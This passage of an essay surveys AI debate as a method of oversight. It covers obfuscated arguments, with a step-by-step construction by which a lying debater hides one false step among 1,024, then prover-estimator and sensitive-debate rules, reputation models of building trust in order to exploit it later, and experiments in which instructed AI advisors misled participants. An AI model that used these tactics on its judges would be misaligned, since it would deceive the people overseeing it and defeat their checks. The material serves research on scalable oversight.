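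A third group could buy feedback on the advisor's accuracy. Each check cost one lottery ticket, and a perfect estimate earned at most two tickets. Given five chances to check, people checked a hesitant advisor 1.58 times on average and a confident one 0.63 times. Confidence therefore helped a wrong advisor in two ways, because people believed him more and checked him less often.

In this experiment, hesitation raised the chance of a check on any given photograph from about 13 to 32 percent. This gives an honest advisor with good evidence a reason to admit some doubt. A liar has more to fear from a check than an advisor who expects to be right, so where checks are available, a judge might treat hesitation as weak evidence of honesty. The participants instead followed the confident advisors. With such judges, an honest advisor who hesitates loses influence unless somebody checks the evidence.

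### Overconfident AI debaters

An advisor can concede at the right moment only if it notices that its case is in trouble. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested this in 60 policy debates between ten language models, all now well over a year old. After each of its three speeches in a debate, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

Each debate has one winner, so well-calibrated estimates of the chance of winning should average 50 percent. The models' estimates averaged 72.9 percent after their opening speeches and 83.3 percent after their last. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides finished by putting their chance at 75 percent or more. Each model gave its estimate before seeing the other side's speech in that round, which may explain some of the optimism, but a calibrated model would allow for a reply it hadn't seen.

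The estimates also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When the instructions gave the chance of winning as exactly 50 percent, the estimates started at an average of 50 percent but still rose to 57.1. Showing the estimates to both sides made almost no difference, so the high estimates do not seem to have been a tactic to intimidate opponents. People are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of college debaters who put their chance of winning at 65 percent on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

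These numbers concern winning, and the policy questions had no agreed right answer, so the experiment does not show how well the models judge whether a claim is true. The models' private reasoning also sometimes did not match the number they gave. In their review of earlier work, Prasad and Nguyen report that language models are fairly well calibrated before RLHF and less so afterwards. Training that makes a model's answers more appealing may therefore make its expressions of doubt less informative.

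Under the cede-or-challenge rule, an overconfident debater, honest or not, will challenge objections that it should cede. A judge who sees an AI debater refuse to cede should therefore be slow to conclude either that it is lying or that its case is strong.

### When a concession is evidence of honesty

Trial lawyers sometimes reveal a damaging fact about their own side before their opponents can, a tactic known as stealing thunder. Suppose a former patient has sued the surgeon, and the surgeon knows that the other doctor will mention it. Bringing it up first helps the surgeon whether or not he is honest, so his current patient learns about the lawsuit but very little about his honesty. If nobody else knew of the lawsuit, a dishonest surgeon would be more likely to keep quiet, so disclosing it would be better evidence of honesty.

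Likely exposure has a different effect on statements of confidence. A liar who says he is 99 percent sure of something false takes a large risk if the truth is about to come out, as the confident advisors did when feedback was free, so he may prefer to hedge. An honest advisor with strong evidence can be definite with little risk, so in these conditions a definite statement is more informative to the judge than a hedged one. If the truth will never come out, a liar can choose whatever level of confidence best persuades the judge.

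A concession can help a judge tell honest advisors from dishonest ones when it weakens the liar's case more. Suppose the judge gives an advisor credit for conceding a valid objection, which raises his chance of convincing her by 10 percentage points. An honest advisor with plenty of other evidence loses 5 points by giving up the disputed claim, so he gains 5 overall and concedes. A liar whose whole case rests on that claim would lose 40 points, so he refuses. But if the claim matters to neither case, both advisors gain by conceding it, so a judge who rewards concessions regardless of how much they weaken a case encourages advisors to make many minor ones.

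The patient may not know enough to tell which claims matter, but she can ask the surgeon at the start what would make him advise against the operation. He might say he would change his mind if a good trial found that exercise works just as well for tears like hers. If the other doctor then shows her such a trial, the surgeon has to withdraw his advice, find a fault in the trial, or explain why the standard he set no longer applies. A dishonest surgeon would try to set a standard he knows nobody can meet, so she should also ask the other doctor whether it is the right one.

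## Knowing that an argument is wrong without finding the error

Suppose the second doctor knows of a good trial in which patients with torn knee cartilage did as well with exercise as with surgery. The surgeon answers with a long explanation of what a tear does inside the joint and why removing the torn piece stops the pain. Every step sounds reasonable. If the trial is right, at least one step must be wrong, but the trial doesn't show which, so the doctor can only tell the patient that the explanation fails somewhere. The surgeon can reply that the trial must be flawed, though he can't identify the flaw either.

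In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated argument problem, in which both debaters know that a long argument is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. Their team encountered it in debates about physics puzzles, after changing the rules to deal with evasion and ambiguity. They had no solution, and in 2025 Buhl and colleagues still listed a solution among the things a safety argument based on debate would need.

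The judge hears nearly the same dispute whether the long argument is sound or not. One debater says that every step holds, and the other says that there must be an error somewhere. Checking a few steps doesn't settle the dispute, because they will almost certainly all be correct even if the argument is obfuscated. Cross-examination doesn't help either. It catches a debater who changes what he meant, but a dishonest debater can commit to every detail of an obfuscated argument from the start, and questioning him can't reveal where the error is because he doesn't know.

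### A number whose factors nobody can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large secret primes. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater says that it does, and relies on a primality test, which can show that a number isn't prime without finding a factor. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal the factors 7 and 13. The honest debater argues in two steps, first that a certain lemma is true, and then that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite (not prime).

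The liar picks a number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. It has no prime factor greater than X.

He chooses X so that neither debater has more reason to doubt one step than the other. The honest debater knows that at least one step is false, but has no known practical way to reliably tell which. If he could, he could keep narrowing the range until he had a factor, and no known method can factor such a number in a practical amount of time. The judge can't find the error by testing a few candidates either, since the smaller factor could be any of more than $10^{308}$ whole numbers. Meanwhile, the liar says that one of the two steps about the primality test must be wrong, and that he can't tell which.

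Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look different. The honest debater might convince the judge that finding an error in the proof about the test would be far easier than factoring RSA-2048. The liar's failure to find an error would then be evidence that the proof is sound, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor wouldn't be evidence that none exists. The judge could also refuse to accept any argument that only divides up a huge range. A reader asked why the judge couldn't check all of the honest argument, which does seem feasible here.

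### One false step in a thousand

They also gave a construction from formal logic in which the error is just as hard to find, and which doesn't depend on factoring. The liar has to defend a false claim F. He chooses a statement A that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and argues:

1. A.
2. A implies F.

Exactly one of the two steps is false. If A is false, the error is in step 1, and step 2 is true because logicians count "A implies F" as true whenever A is false. If A is true, the error is in step 2, because a true statement can't imply a false one. For example, the surgeon might say that most of the patient's pain comes from the tear, and that if it does, an operation will help her more than exercise. A doctor who trusts the trial can reject the conclusion without knowing which of the surgeon's two claims is false.

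The liar then supports each step with two more. For A, he picks another even-odds statement B and argues that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. He does the same for "A implies F" with a statement C. There are now four steps, and which one is false depends on whether A, B and C are true.

| A is | And | The only false step |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | B implies A |
| False | B is false | If B implies A, then A |
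| True | C is true | C implies that A implies F |
| True | C is false | If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F |

Supporting A with "B" and "B implies A" would introduce an additional false step, "B", if A were true and B false, although that structure seems simpler. "B implies A" can't be false when A is true, so that step adds no errors to the half of the liar's argument that is already correct.

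Each split doubles the number of steps and leaves one of them false. After ten splits there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ steps. A judge who checks 20 of them at random finds the false one with probability

$$\frac{20}{1024} \approx 0.02,$$

and she would have to check 512 for an even chance. An honest debater who picks a half to examine at each split has to guess right ten times in a row, so his chance is one in 1,024. If she asks him about any single step, he can truthfully say only that it is about 99.9 percent likely to be right. A scoring rule for stated probabilities would reward him for this slight doubt on average, but she would need hundreds of checks to see the benefit.

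Barnes and Christiano describe a looser version for ordinary language. The liar looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support his answer if the judge wrongly accepts it. He argues for the sub-claim, argues that it implies his answer, and repeats the procedure. After many repetitions, he is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend his answer easily.

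The researchers thought they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the errors except by checking every step. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. It was also less clear how much such arguments would help a liar in free-form debates, where he already has easier tactics such as ambiguity.

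In a later comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes wrote that her recipe might not work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with arguments built from independent lines of evidence. The logical construction always produces one false step in 1,024, but it is much less clear how often a liar could do as well on a real question about icebergs or knees.

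### Why the obvious replies fall short

The judge could treat an argument as suspicious if it is very long and fails when any one step fails. Unfortunately, an honest argument that starts from what a layperson understands can look the same. Barnes and Christiano sketched two honest arguments about physics puzzles, and one already had around 30 steps with less than half of it written out. To side with the honest debater on a single step, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of it, which they thought was probably too much to expect. Small doubts also add up. If each of 1,024 independent steps is 99.9 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only

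$$0.999^{1024} \approx 0.36.$$

The judge can still protect herself by rejecting every argument of this kind, and Barnes has said that she never disputed this. But the judge would then also reject honest advisors who have no shorter argument to offer.

She also can't rely on the fact that an obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how the liar came to his view. An honest expert often reaches a conclusion through shortcuts learned from experience, and then has to build a different, longer argument for someone who doesn't know them.

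The expert could appeal to experience. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems might say that the liar has set this one up in a way that tends to hide mistakes. His feeling may be good evidence for him, but the judge has only his word for it. A liar can say the same about an honest argument, so the mimicry argument applies in full. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90 percent confident far more often than they can spell out, in a reasonable time, steps that would justify the same confidence in a layperson.

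The debaters could instead argue about whether an error would have been easy to find. If the honest debater can show that his opponent would have spotted any error in the honest argument, the failure to name one counts against the opponent. But the honest debater may not know whether his opponent would have spotted an error, and his reasons for thinking so may again rest on experience.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way to settle this with a planted problem. In the dispute about RSA-2048, the honest debater multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a copy of the liar that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. He knows the answer, so he can expose the copy if it answers incorrectly. If the copy says it doesn't know, that suggests the liar had no basis for similar claims about RSA-2048.

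The copy must not be able to tell the planted problem from a real one, and both must be about equally hard. Replying to a reader of the post, its authors conceded that they had no useful way to define that similarity in general. Some kinds of problem are infeasible to plant. For example, it can be too hard to come up with even one puzzle and its solution when the puzzle is built on a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure that nobody knows how to run backwards. The second doctor could try something similar by showing the surgeon the scan of a former patient whose recovery he already knows about, but he would have to find a scan about as hard to read as this patient's.

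The debaters could also write out their whole arguments before the dispute starts, so that each can go through the other's line by line. This works for arguments short enough to write out and check, but debate was supposed to let a judge trust a huge argument after seeing only a small part of it. The theoretical results behind that hope, including the one for cross-examination, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own resources.

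### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules under which an honest debater doesn't have to identify the error. One debater, the *prover*, defends an answer. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely each part of the prover's argument is to be true.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
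2. The prover splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of another.
4. The prover picks a sub-claim whose probability he thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They split that sub-claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one simple enough for the human judge to decide.

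In the older rules, the opponent chose which sub-claim to pursue, so an honest opponent had to know where the error was. Here the prover has to find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities. In each round he receives

$$w\,s\,(v-p),$$

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here $p$ is the probability under dispute, and $s$ is +1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if he called it too high and 0 if he accepted it. The value $v$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false, and $w$ is a weight that grows from round to round. In the last round, the judge decides $v$. In earlier rounds, $v$ comes from a random draw based on the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of sub-claims, so an estimator who contradicts himself can lose points before the judge has decided anything.

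Suppose the surgeon's explanation has ten steps, exactly one is false, and neither he nor the other doctor knows which. The doctor, as estimator, gives each step a 90 percent chance of being true. For simplicity, let the judge check whichever step the surgeon picks, with a weight of 1. If he says that 90 percent is too low, he gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of

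$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

He also averages zero if he says it is too high. He could profit only if he knew more than the doctor about where the error was. The doctor can therefore answer the argument by being accurate about his own uncertainty.

Suppose that all ten steps are true and the doctor is the liar. Like the honest doctor, he says that one step is false, that he doesn't know which, and that each has a 90 percent chance of being true. The surgeon can pick any step, call the estimate too low and gain 0.1. But the doctor has completely rejected a true conclusion while being off by only 10 percentage points on each step. With a thousand steps, he would be off by only 0.1 percentage points on each.

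For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise success to an honest prover only if his argument is *stable*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if the chance that its conclusion is wrong is never more than $\rho$ times the largest chance that any one sub-claim is wrong. A chain of ten necessary steps has $\rho = 10$. Their example of a more stable argument is a review in which two thirds of the studies find that a drug works. The majority changes only if a sixth of all the studies prove worthless, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so $\rho = 4$. To dismiss this conclusion, an estimator must assign the favourable studies an average of at least 25 percent doubt, and the prover can challenge him on one of them. The weight $w$ also grows by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so that an honest prover who catches the estimator late still gains more than he lost.

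"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest prover who has a stable argument and can answer each sub-claim himself earns at least a small fixed reward on average, whatever the estimator does. It also proves that for any dishonest prover, even one whose argument is unstable, there is an estimator who keeps the prover's reward for wrong answers close to zero and needs not much more computation than the prover. The rules therefore protect the judge from obfuscated arguments, but they also reject true conclusions for which the prover has only unstable arguments.

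The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructs it using the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice. Training would have to find it some other way. The bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in each split. Going from two sub-claims to ten raises this factor from 64 to about a billion. The first (2025) version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, which the 2026 revision fixed with a new definition of stability.

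The result also depends on the two debaters knowing similar things. A reader of the 2025 post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes they have the same knowledge to draw on, as two copies of one AI model would. Two human doctors may know different things. If the surgeon knows which of his ten steps is false and the other doctor doesn't, the surgeon can pick a true step every time and gain 0.1.

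### Objecting that an argument is fragile

The three researchers who found and fixed the mistake in the 2025 theorem also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler set of rules. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let the opponent object to the way an argument hangs together, without giving any probabilities for its parts:

1. The prover splits his claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true.
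2. His opponent calculates how easily errors in those answers could overturn the claim. The measure is the same $\rho$ as before. If it exceeds a limit set in advance, the prover loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and they repeat the procedure on it.
4. When they reach the last level, the judge checks the one sub-claim that is left.

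Suppose the prover says that two thirds of the published papers on a question support his claim, when in fact most don't. He must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers he counts as supporting it, so checking one of those at random exposes him at least one time in four. If he says that 50 out of 99 papers support him, a single error could overturn the majority, and his opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under these rules, the prover loses if he relies on such a narrow majority.

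With $d$ levels, each run of the debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. If $\rho$ is 4 and there are three levels, this minimum is one in 64, and at that rate 200 runs catch a wrong answer about 96 percent of the time. The judge makes one decision per run. Without the debate, she would face 970,299 decisions if each split has 99 sub-claims.

This method's guarantee holds for each individual question, while that of the older prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Honest play is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. The opponent only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims. He doesn't need to know which ones are false or adapt to a particular liar.

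Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do substantially better if the judge is a black box, meaning that the debaters can ask for her verdicts but can't make use of how she reaches them. In the logical construction, both halves of every split are necessary, so $\rho$ is 2. With ten levels, $\rho^d$ is 1,024, the total number of steps. By their formula, a judge who wants to be right at least 90 percent of the time, whether or not such an argument contains an error, has to make about 820 checks, even with an honest opponent helping her. Barnes had said that the 2025 protocol didn't solve the original examples, and the new result explains why better rules of the same kind wouldn't solve this example.

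In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study a method in which a single AI system has to prove its answer without an opponent. One version of their result also requires that the conclusion still hold if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it are wrong. Long mathematical proofs don't have this property, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to write such proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step, and using debate only for claims that need human judgement.

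An honest advisor with a long chain of such claims needs a different kind of argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote in 2025 that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, although somebody has to know that the evidence is independent. For example, ten studies that use the same faulty questionnaire can all be wrong for the same reason.

The patient could use the idea without any calculation. The second doctor can tell her that the surgeon's explanation fails if any one step is wrong, and she can test this by asking the surgeon whether he would still operate if, say, the fourth step were false. A dishonest doctor could raise the same objection to an honest surgeon's explanation, and it would be just as true. But an honest surgeon may have other evidence for his advice, such as how earlier patients with similar tears recovered, and the objection gives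 him a reason to present it.

Nobody appears to have tried either set of rules with human judges. Irving said in 2025 that he hoped for more experiments with people, and that earlier experiments had been too weak to detect the obfuscation problem. In the closest attempt, *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on questions about long reading passages, with larger models as judges. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, and they argue that the models' small size alone doesn't explain the failure. But their provers often struggled to write sub-claims relevant to the original claim, so the models may have been too weak to play the game. The debates were also short and contained no deliberately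 hidden errors, so they didn't test whether the rules protect a judge from obfuscated arguments.

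## Track records, and why an honest advisor may shade its advice

The patient with the torn cartilage may have known her surgeon for years. If he was right about her back and her wrist, she has a reason to believe him about her knee even if she can't follow his argument. A liar would have to give good advice the whole time he was building such a record.

Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, distinguishes two ways past conduct can matter. People trust someone when they expect him to act in a certain way, typically because he would lose future business if he didn't. He has a reputation when they believe he has a certain trait, such as honesty or competence. A surgeon who would lose all his patients after one scandal may be safe to consult even if he is unscrupulous, but only while he expects to stay in business.

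Both depend on people recognising him. Cabral's seller saves an amount $e$ by delivering a bad product, and then nobody buys under his name again. If he can start afresh under a new name at a cost of $A$, he stays honest only if

$$A > \frac{e}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is what a dollar in the next period is worth to him today. If he saves 45 dollars by cheating and $\delta$ is 0.9, a new name has to cost him more than 50 dollars. A judge therefore has reason to be wary of an advisor with no record, although every honest advisor also starts without one.

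### Building trust in order to spend it

A dishonest advisor may give good advice to build trust that he can exploit later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an advisor whose motives the listener doesn't know, and who can show that he is reliable only through his actions. He becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point he may benefit from using that credibility to deceive the listener.

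Suppose a dishonest surgeon can mislead the patient now about something small and gain $s$, or advise her well now and mislead her later about something large and gain $L$. If she catches him in a lie, she never listens to him again. He waits if

$$qL > s,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the large opportunity arrives while she still trusts him. If he would earn 100 dollars from an unnecessary knee brace and 5,000 from an unnecessary implant, he recommends the brace only if $q$ is below 2 percent. Otherwise he gives the same good advice about braces as an honest surgeon. Her estimate of his honesty should then stay where it was, however many times he has been right about braces.

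Aphyer followed this plan in the first chess game, and Alex ended up trusting him more than Zane, the honest advisor. Aphyer misjudged $q$, expecting the game to last longer than it did.

The patient should therefore give most weight to past advice that the surgeon had a strong reason to falsify. If he talked her out of an implant two years ago, when he would have earned as much from it as he would now, that is better evidence of his honesty than twenty sound opinions about sprains. Even then, he may have given up that fee to win her trust and earn a larger one later.

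### How long a record has to be

A liar who doesn't wait can still be hard to identify if he seldom lies. Suppose the patient regularly consults two doctors. She knows that one is honest and the other takes money from an implant maker, but not which is which. They disagree on one question in twenty, and only those disagreements help her tell which one is honest. She later finds out who was right in each, and the honest doctor is right four times in five. She decides to trust whichever doctor is first to have been right two more times than the other.

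After two disagreements, the honest doctor is two ahead with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$, and the liar with probability $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Otherwise they are level and she starts again. On average she needs

$$\frac{2}{0.64 + 0.04} \approx 2.9$$

disagreements, or about 59 questions, and she then picks the honest doctor 94 percent of the time. Neither chess game reached 40 moves, and neither judge could look up who had been right after each one. The patient may not ask 59 medical questions in ten years.

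### True advice that a biased advisor would also give

Concern for a good record can also lead an advisor who is on the judge's side to give dishonest advice. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagines a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. A racist would also advise against it, so if she says what she thinks, the policy maker may suspect her of racism and discount her advice on other matters. To avoid this, she may recommend a policy she believes is a mistake.

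Morris's advisor wants exactly what the decision maker wants, and she cares about her reputation only because she will have useful advice to give later. When she lies to protect her reputation, she is no longer an honest advisor in the strict sense, even though she means well.

Suppose, for example, that the patient will ask the same surgeon about her knee this year and her hip next year. Each joint has a 50 percent chance of needing an operation, and his examination gives the right answer three times in four. He is equally likely to mean well or to be paid by an implant maker. If he is paid, he wants her to have as much treatment as possible and cares equally about both years. She chooses an amount of treatment between 0 and 1. The right amount is 1 if the joint needs an operation and 0 if it doesn't, and her loss is the square of the difference between her choice and the right amount. Her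 best choice is therefore the probability that the joint needs an operation. Afterwards she learns whether the joint needed one.

1. Next year, the surgeon has no reputation left to protect. If he means well, he reports what he found. If he is in the implant maker's pay, he says "operate" whatever he found. How seriously she takes "operate" depends on his reputation: she puts the chance that she needs the operation at 53 percent if she is only 20 percent sure that he means well, and at 75 percent if she is certain of it.
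2. Suppose a well-meaning surgeon also tells the truth this year, and a corrupt one again says "operate" every time. Bayes' rule then gives the reputations in the table below.
3. A well-meaning surgeon finds that the knee needs an operation. If he says so, his reputation falls even if he turns out to be right. If he says the opposite, it rises to 100 percent even if he turns out to be wrong.
4. He weighs the two years against each other. Lying makes her choose 0.25 this year instead of 0.58, when his own finding points to 0.75, and this raises her expected loss by about 0.222. His better reputation lowers her expected loss next year by about 0.019. He lies if the hip matters more than about twelve times as much as the knee.

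| Surgeon's advice this year | What she learns afterwards | Chance that he means well |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | The knee needed it | 43% |
| Operate | The knee didn't need it | 20% |
| Don't operate | Either | 100% |

Once well-meaning surgeons often say "don't operate" regardless of what they found, the patient learns less about her knee from hearing it, so a lie does less harm and becomes more tempting. "Operate" becomes stronger evidence of corruption, and a corrupt surgeon has less reason to say it because she won't believe him anyway. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, no information passes in the first round, so she decides about her knee as if she had asked nobody.

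In Spence's job market, people who wanted more strongly to stand out from less productive workers would pay more readily for education, but its cost would stay the same. Here, well-meaning advisors signal by giving false advice, which harms the current decision. That harm shrinks as more of them do it, so the more they all want to stand out from the corrupt advisors, the harder it becomes.

Track records can still help judges. Morris points out that biased advisors may also sometimes tell the truth to protect their reputations, and that reputation helps the decision maker work out whom she is dealing with. If well-meaning advisors still tell the truth, she gains from keeping track. Advice is guaranteed to become uninformative only when the current decision is unimportant compared with later ones, which is also when bad advice does the least harm.

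The argument also holds only if everybody knows the direction of the bias. If liars always want the opposite of what is best for the judge, as Sobel assumed, true advice doesn't make anyone look like a liar. An advisor who can later prove what he saw has a reason to tell the truth, because his reputation then depends on it. An advisor who dislikes lying also has some reason to tell the truth.

*Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that in some circumstances unbiased experts take the politically incorrect position to protect their reputations. A judge therefore can't correct for shading by assuming that advisors always shade away from the suspicious answer.

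### Hedging in the open

Zane felt the same temptation after the first chess game, when he wondered whether he should have kept quiet about a pawn sacrifice that was sound but looked suspicious. He thought keeping quiet would have been risky, and doubted he could have done it well. Alex was already winning when the sacrifice came up, so Zane's silence would have done Alex little harm. Going by Morris's model, this is when an advisor is most tempted to shade his advice.

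A reader replied that an advisor can hedge without hiding anything. The advisor can say which move he thinks is best, admit that it looks suspicious, and recommend another in case the judge fears he is lying. The judge then hears what the advisor believes and can still choose the safer move.

A well-meaning surgeon could tell the patient that he thinks she needs the operation, but that she has reason to doubt him and should try three months of exercise first. If a corrupt surgeon says the same and she chooses exercise, he loses the sale, at least for now. He gains only if his apparent candour persuades her to have the operation anyway. A liar advising on a chess game can abuse this approach more easily, by praising a good move that he knows the judge will reject and offering a losing move as the cautious choice. Open hedging therefore protects the judge only if she can assess the cautious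 option herself or has another reason to think it safe.

### Advice that never changes and advice that does

Patients may suspect that a surgeon who gives the same advice at every visit is being paid to give it, or that he didn't know what he was talking about if he changes his mind. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, tested whether people hold both consistency and changes of mind against an advisor.

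In an experiment at Waseda University in Japan, 262 people played a game with a virtual pot. A blue pot held three blue balls and two red ones, and a red pot held three red and two blue. In each round, the advisor drew three balls, putting each one back, and told the judge "blue" or "red". She then guessed the colour of the pot. It stayed the same for all 10 or 20 rounds, and she learned it only at the end. An unbiased advisor earned money when she guessed correctly, while a biased one earned money whenever she guessed his favourite colour. The judges knew the chance that the advisor was unbiased, which was 50, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the group.

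A judge with no other information should always follow the hint, because it is more likely to be right than wrong even if the advisor is probably biased. But judges whose human advisor might be biased followed only about 75 percent of the hints. When the advisor changed his hint, the odds that the judge followed it fell by more than half. Each further repetition of the same hint lowered the odds by about a fifth.

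When judges knew that the advisor was unbiased, repetition no longer made them less likely to follow the advice, but a change of hint still did. This supports the idea that they took repetition as a sign of bias and revision as a sign of ignorance. After the game, judges were also more inclined to think their advisor unbiased if he had changed his hints more often. So changing his hint made an advisor look more honest but made the judge less likely to follow his new advice.

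Some of this distrust of revisions was sensible. Unbiased human advisors should have counted all the balls they had seen, but 89.5 percent of their hints matched the majority of the last three. If an advisor who goes by the last three balls says "blue" three times and then "red", each hint is equally good evidence, so blue is still the better guess. Kamijo and colleagues argue that this doesn't justify distrust of repetition, because a run of blue hints from such an advisor is good evidence for a blue pot.

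Some judges drew one ball of their own in each round. Their rate of correct guesses didn't fall, and they rejected more of the wrong hints. In theory the rate could have fallen, because a judge with her own evidence has grounds for rejecting good advice.

Other judges got their hints from a simple program whose rules they knew, including that it would give the wrong hint by mistake 10 percent of the time. Judges followed the program about 6 percentage points more often than they followed people (an imprecise estimate), and repetition put them off much less. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that algorithmic advice could help where people distrust experts. However, the difference was largest, at about 15 points, when the advisor was biased and its hints were therefore no better than chance, so much of the extra trust was misplaced.

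### When nobody tells the judge who was right

The theory assumes that a judge who sees a bad record will act on it. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments with conversational AI, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. One question was whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water.

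They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. Jones and colleagues had instructed the advisor to build a record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Only some participants learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how many adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

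| Experiment and advisor | Participant's confidence in own answer | Learned right answers? | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Low | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | Low | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | High, and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | High, and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI | High | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
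| 4, human | High | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students relied less on an AI that had misled them four times. But 61 percent still took its answer, well above the 40 percent or so who would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. In the second, with 128 students who didn't learn the right answers, the AI's record made no difference.

Those two experiments took place at different times, so for the third Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to the conditions. They also gave the AI a harder task, which was to talk each participant out of the correct answer they were surest of. Again, the AI's track record mattered only to participants who had learned the right answers. Among the others, the always-wrong AI led 48 to 38 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

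Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message naming the AI's answer. In the final round, 17 percent of them adopted that answer, compared with 42 percent of those who had a conversation. A good record still helped when students received feedback, as 25 percent followed a message from an AI that had always been right and 6 percent followed one from an AI that had always been wrong.

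In the fourth experiment, some of the advisors were other participants. Jones and colleagues told both the human and the AI advisors which answer to defend. Across all five conversations, AI advisors prevailed 83 percent of the time and human advisors 65 percent. In the first four, the advisor agreed with the participant half the time and was usually right. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed and was wrong half the time, and the averages were lower, about 71 percent for AI advisors and 48 percent for human advisors.

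A good record helped the AI but not the human advisors. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisors often knew too little to explain even a correct answer well. Their poor explanations may have offset the credit they got for being right.

People also believed the AI before it had any record. When advisor and participant disagreed in the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the AI's view prevailed 83 percent of the time and a human advisor's 50 percent. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high and falls only when people learn of errors. In everyday use, people often consult an AI about things they can't check, so they may never learn of its errors.

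These participants earned nothing for correct answers, so they had little reason to resist. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) put money at stake. People who might win £97 decided how much of it to give to charity after chatting with an AI, chatting with another person or getting no advice. They rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisors, but average donations didn't differ significantly (£25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none). The AI and human advisors who suggested a sum both suggested about £36, so it may not have mattered much whom people trusted.

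### What people noticed about the record

Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues could detect some of the AI's errors. In the third experiment, when participants received no feedback, the AI persuaded 81 percent of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer in the first four conversations, but only 48 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Yet those who had resisted its false claims trusted it as much in the fifth conversation as the other participants did. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

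Even participants who recognised that the AI was unreliable didn't know why. In the first experiment, they gave the always-wrong AI 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. They rated the likelihood that it was making mistakes at 5.7 and the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9. The second explanation was correct. Participants could learn from its wrong answers that it was unreliable, but hardly anything about whether it was honest. That difference affects how a judge should respond. If an advisor is just bad at probability, the judge can ask about something else, but this won't reliably work with a liar, who chooses which answers to get wrong.

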